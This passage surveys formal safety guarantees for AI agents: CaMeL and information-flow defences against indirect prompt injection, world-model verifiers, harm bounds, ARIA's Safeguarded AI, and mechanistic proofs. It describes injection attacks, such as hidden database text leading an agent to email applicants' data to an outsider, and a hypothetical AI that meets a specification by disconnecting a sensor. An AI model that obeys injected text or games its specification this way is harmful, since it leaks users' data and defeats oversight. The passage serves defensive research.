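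The effect on speed depends on the software. Chavan found that one tool slowed most of the models by less than 4%, while another slowed them by 9% to 13% and needed several seconds to prepare each new format. In a different setup, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that answers to school maths problems took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

A grammar can ensure that an agent's email command is well formed, but the email may still go to a criminal. Anyone who can write a message, file or web page that an agent reads can put instructions in it. This attack is known as indirect prompt injection. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, limits what such text can do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts:

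1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program. It never sees the contents of messages, files or web pages.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, processes those contents when the program calls for it, for example to write a summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before every action, it checks rules such as a ban on sending private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

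Suppose a user asks the agent to send Julie a summary of all the job applications. The program reads the applications, has the second model summarise them, and sends the result to Julie. If an application contains an instruction to email everything to an outsider, the program won't do so, because it has no step for that and nothing in an application can add one. The guarantee covers any text an applicant could write, but not the user's own request, which the design treats as trusted.

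The hidden instruction can still make the summary false or influence which of the program's existing branches the agent takes. If the program pays any invoice marked "approved", an attacker can write "approved" on an invoice, and only an additional rule would stop the payment.

The interpreter can also miss some dependencies on untrusted data. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the interpreter may label the "no" as trusted, even though it depends on the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's programs are written in a form of Python, whose error handling and other features make the flow of information hard to analyse. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) instead defines a small language for agents and gives a computer-checked proof of a stronger property. Roughly, untrusted inputs can't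 change the probabilities of the agent's visible actions, except by preventing the program from finishing. This property would rule out the invoice attack, but also any legitimate use of the word "approved", unless the programmer makes an explicit exception.

### Protected agents can pass on an attack

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL in each agent doesn't protect a group of agents. In their test, a coordinating agent instructed one agent to fetch job applications from a database and another to send a summary to Julie. The coordinator put the summary in its instruction to the second agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, including text that an attacker had hidden in the database, and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The fix is to pass data separately from instructions and have the interpreter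 refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They tested both versions with 949 attacks on each of five models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
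| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 still resisted every attack, but its only protection was its training, which gives no guarantee against new attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a public competition in which every leading model failed at least sometimes against attackers who adapted their methods.

The protection makes agents less useful. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Passing data separately lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the strongest two. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write its whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that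 step.

Stricter rules can block more of an agent's ordinary work. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent with a prepared plan on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues had adapted for groups of agents. Four of 949 attacks succeeded before the system controlled how information could flow between tools. Adding that control stopped all four, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. About half of the runs ended at the new check, typically because the plan used untrusted data in a sensitive action. Such a rule can block an agent from paying the amount shown on an invoice, for example.

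*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares a rule that blocks important actions once the agent has read anything untrusted with a more selective rule that checks the origin of the values each action uses, and so permits some actions that the first rejects. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that rearranging agents and tools can recover only part of the usefulness lost to restrictions, and proposes work on ways to release particular information from them. Each release would make the guarantee depend on the added assumption that the released information is safe to use.

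A rule can also miss an attack that its author didn't foresee. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested an agent that could change files only if Lean, a program that verifies proofs, confirmed that each action met certain conditions. The system blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and blocked none of the legitimate destructive actions. The rest of the unsafe actions got through because the conditions didn't cover them, and the system's log showed which conditions needed extending.

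## Whether broader guarantees for large models are possible

The designs in the last section limit what a language model can say or do, but a permitted answer or action can still hurt someone. Some researchers want guarantees about the consequences too. Others think that would take knowledge of the world that nobody has.

### Checking a proposal instead of the network

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a guarantee from three parts. A world model describes the effects of the system's outputs mathematically. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

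The verifier can check the network's outputs one at a time. Suppose a language model controls the gates of a reservoir that must stay below 95% full. The sensors put the level between 60% and 70%. According to the world model, the level rises by 0 to 2 percentage points an hour when the gates are closed. If the language model proposes closing them for ten hours, the level would reach at most 70 + 20 = 90%, so the verifier accepts. It rejects a proposal to close them for 15 hours, because the level could reach 100%.

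Neither calculation uses the network's weights or its prompt, so nobody has to verify the network over all inputs. This holds even if the network has billions of parameters and the prompt is unlike anything in its training data. The Simplex monitor takes the same approach to a car's braking, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend it to systems with much wider effects, such as household robots and medical advisers.

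The guarantee now depends on the world model. If a storm can raise the water level by 4 points an hour, keeping the gates closed for ten hours could take it over the top. An engineer can allow for storms by widening the model's range to 0 to 4 points an hour, but then the verifier accepts closing the gates for at most about six hours, even in dry weather. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people in the same way, as a range of possible behaviours.

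They also give a simple way to account for uncertainty about the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and one step a second, this lower bound is about 92% after a day and practically zero after a year.

### Bounding harm when the right theory is unknown

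Engineers may not know which of several theories of how the world works is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose bounding the risk of an action with a theory that is both plausible and cautious. The system multiplies each theory's plausibility, given the data so far, by the chance of harm that theory predicts, and uses the theory with the highest product to set the bound.

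| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

Theory B gives the bound of 20%, so a system that tolerates at most a 1% risk would reject the action. The bound is valid if A or B is true, but not if C is.

The bound holds once the true theory has become the most plausible one. The cautious theory's product of plausibility and predicted harm is at least as high as the true theory's, and its plausibility is no higher, so it must predict at least as much harm. Bengio and colleagues show that the true theory does become the most plausible with enough independent observations, as long as the system gave it some weight at the start. They don't say how many observations are enough in general. They also derive bounds for observations that aren't independent.

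The result for independent observations assumes that no two theories make identical predictions about the data, which excludes the main difficulty with uncovered regions. Two theories can agree on everything observed so far but disagree about an untried action, with one predicting a 0.1% chance of harm and the other 50%. If the system initially treats the first theory as a thousand times more plausible, it will still do so after a million observations, because each one fits both theories equally well. Multiplying each theory's plausibility by its predicted risk gives about 0.001 and 0.0005. The bound is the larger product, so it is 0.1% even if the true risk is 50%. Using the highest risk that any theory predicts would avoid this mistake, but for almost any new action, some theory will predict disaster.

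Bengio and colleagues leave collecting data about harm to future work. They also point out that an agent might find ways to cause harm that the system doesn't record.

### What Safeguarded AI had produced by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's decisions in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, success depends on demonstrating that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain.

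ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain many of the same abilities soon anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical systems. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann added that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

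By December 2026 the programme had produced mostly groundwork. It had funded 22 theory projects, some of them finished, to develop common languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Another team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and was still working with companies to build and test tools. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes no gatekeeper in routine use.

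The newest projects are about cybersecurity. ARIA is giving eight teams £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure, including code on millions of Android devices. A good precedent is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, which withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Software also suits proofs because engineers know the exact rules a program follows. Success there would therefore be weak evidence that anyone can build an adequate world model of a hospital, where the rules aren't known exactly.

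### The missing models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody has anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. For example, whether a molecule poisons a patient depends on the state of that patient's cells, which nobody can measure in full. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody can answer such questions from physics alone. They would estimate the missing facts from data and allow for the uncertainty.

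Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one proposal of this kind would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for making AI systems themselves safe.

Models of people are even harder to build. A reservoir can't fill faster than water flows into it, but no comparable law limits what a million readers will do with a chatbot's advice. If the world model allows readers to do anything, then for almost any answer it will include some reader who misuses it, and the verifier will reject nearly everything. Justifying a narrower range of behavior requires evidence about how people act, including how they respond to a new kind of AI.

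Developers could train a world model on data instead of writing one, but a trained model also has to extrapolate, so its predictions for unfamiliar actions may be unreliable. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, Yu concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in its memory, planning or later updates can still lead to dangerous decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. That would make the proofs easier, but someone would still have to show that the symbolic model is accurate where there is no data.

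Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though doing so doesn't make them true. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That argument seems weaker, because a proof of safety has to cover every way an action could cause harm, while a plan only has to be right about the steps it uses.

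### What no prompt filter can promise

In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved a limit on making a language model safe for every prompt. They analysed a model whose outputs are a mixture of good behaviour and, with a small weight α, bad behaviour, and assumed that the two remain statistically distinguishable as the text gets longer. Under this and some technical conditions, they proved that some prompt makes the bad behaviour dominate. The prompt length required grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles it. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore can't guarantee safety against prompts of unlimited length. The theorem doesn't rule out safety for short prompts, and real models may not fit its assumptions.

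In 2025 Sarah Ball and colleagues studied separate filters that screen prompts before a language model receives them. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there can be language models for which no efficient filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also described a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is intractable. These results don't show that filtering is this hard for every commercial model, or that filters fail on most harmful prompts in practice.

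Several kinds of guarantee are compatible with the theorems because these guarantees don't depend on recognising harmful prompts. Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies only if the bad behaviour has a nonzero probability, and a grammar gives every forbidden token a probability of zero. The guarantees from CaMeL's checks on actions, VALID's limits on answers and the reservoir's verifier hold for every prompt. Sampling certificates are also compatible with the theorems, because they don't cover the worst prompt.

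### Proofs from a network's mechanism

A gatekeeper doesn't need to know how the network works, but other researchers try to work out how it does and use that understanding in a proof. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues did this for 151 very small transformers. The main ones had one layer and picked the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Testing such a network on every possible input takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs.

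Understanding how the network works can make the proof much shorter. These networks give more weight to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most weight. If a researcher can bound how much more weight a larger number gets than a smaller one, and how much the other numbers can interfere, the result covers every list of four numbers. The proof checks how a few numbers interact, without running the network on most lists.

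Shorter proofs gave looser guarantees. When the number of steps grew roughly with the cube of the vocabulary, the proved accuracy was within about five percentage points of the true figure. With fewer steps, it was usually more than ten points below. The main reason was that weights never match a simple explanation exactly. A short proof has to assume the worst case for each small deviation, and these worst cases add up.

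Wilson Wu and colleagues had similar difficulties the same year with one-hidden-layer networks that learned an operation on 120 abstract symbols. Their proof ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. A useful proof about a language model would have to cover far more inputs, with a much greater speedup over checking each one.

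An alternative is to extract the algorithm a network has learned and discard the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a tool that analysed a network trained to add numbers and wrote the algorithm it found as Python code. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The proof covers only the code, so the guarantee applies only if the system runs the code instead of the network. The method also requires a skill that can be described compactly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that a physicist can write down a method for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother.

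### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

A less demanding goal is to estimate how often a network fails, even if the failures are too rare to appear in a sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often each model would choose particular tokens whose true frequency was between one in 100,000 inputs and one in a billion.

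Some of the methods search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for how unlikely those inputs are. Another method records the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, splits each record into a part that makes the token more likely and a remainder, and combines every such part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did. Both approaches were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and searching was the more accurate of the two.

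Both methods can also give wrong estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero. Combining parts tends to overestimate because it treats the parts as independent when they aren't.

Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one in ten sets of internal values passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on for six thresholds, the estimate is one in a million. At each stage, the method generates new internal values from a statistical model of ordinary ones, so its accuracy depends on that model. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better than the combining method on the one-layer and four-layer networks and nearly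 matched it on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, the combining method could do better because it tends to overestimate. None of these methods gives a proven upper limit on the probability.

A reliable estimate of the failure rate would describe only one source of inputs, but it could allow for limited changes in how common each input is. If no input is more than c times as common in use as in that source, the failure rate in use is at most c times the estimated rate. A rate of one in a trillion would therefore rise to at most one in a million if no input became more than a million times as common. Ordinary sampling would need about three trillion prompts to support an estimate that low. However, an attacker who keeps sending one prompt can make it far more than a million times as common.

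Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that now tries to calculate such rates directly from a network's weights. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the aim as estimating the chance of a catastrophic failure without having seen one. In 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* presented a method that is more efficient than sampling on wide networks with random weights. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the test networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and the method's advantage was even greater for rare outputs.

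Those networks have almost 200,000 weights between their hidden layers alone, but the weights are random and follow simple statistical laws. Training gives weights a structure that the method would have to find. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that even doing as well as sampling on most of its larger trained models, one of which has 432 parameters, would be a major research breakthrough.

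### When proofs become cheap

Formal proofs used to take years of expert work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof's 17 million lines of Lean as correct the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed it too.

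A small program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to read all those lines. People do have to read the statement being proved, but it is only a few lines long, and mathematicians agree on what it means. The claim that a chatbot's advice never harms anyone, however, has no agreed formal statement.

Making proofs easier to produce should help wherever people already have a good statement to prove. AI could prove that a verifier's code is sound, which would deal with the bugs that keep turning up in the verification competition. It could also derive safe braking rules, like those that Teuber and colleagues checked networks against, for many more machines. But it can't prove a false property, and half the control networks in the competition's cersyve benchmark violated the properties they were checked for. It also doesn't remove the exponential number of cases in a large network, unless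 the network has structure that a shorter proof can use.

Proofs can also cover the software around a language model. Koomullil tries to prove only that an output meets a stated condition, not that it is factually correct. One check blocks an answer if the retrieved documents contradict too much of it. In a test, it caught every contradiction the experimenters had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. However, the proof assumes that another model's judgements about contradictions are correct.

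Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them. AI can also draft specifications and assumptions, which reduces the labour, but checking whether a draft matches the world still takes experiments or expert knowledge. Mistakes may also become more harmful. If a specification says that the reservoir's sensor must never read above 95%, an AI system searching for any plan that provably meets it might disconnect the sensor.

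### Where the sides part

The main disagreement is whether anyone can model enough of the world outside software. Critics would have good reason to reconsider if a gatekeeper ran for years in a hospital or on a power grid, allowed most useful actions, and stayed within its proved limit on accidents even when events occurred that its designers hadn't foreseen. Repeated accidents in which every proof was valid but the world model was wrong would give supporters reason to reconsider.

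Dalrymple and colleagues also think guaranteed systems could remain competitive with ordinary ones, while Hatfield-Dodds expects that restricting AI to verified tools would make it uncompetitive. Current evidence favours Hatfield-Dodds, since even CaMeL's narrower guarantee made agents noticeably less successful at ordinary tasks. That would change if a protected agent performed as well as an unprotected one on such tasks.

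Researchers don't yet know whether trained networks have enough structure to support proofs and estimates based on their mechanisms. Matching sampling on the 432-parameter model would be a start. A much stronger result would be to predict a rare failure in a trained language model from its weights, before anyone had seen it, and then confirm the predicted rate with billions of test prompts. If the bounds from short proofs keep getting looser as networks grow, even when researchers understand the main mechanism, the unexplained part of the weights may be too large for any useful guarantee.
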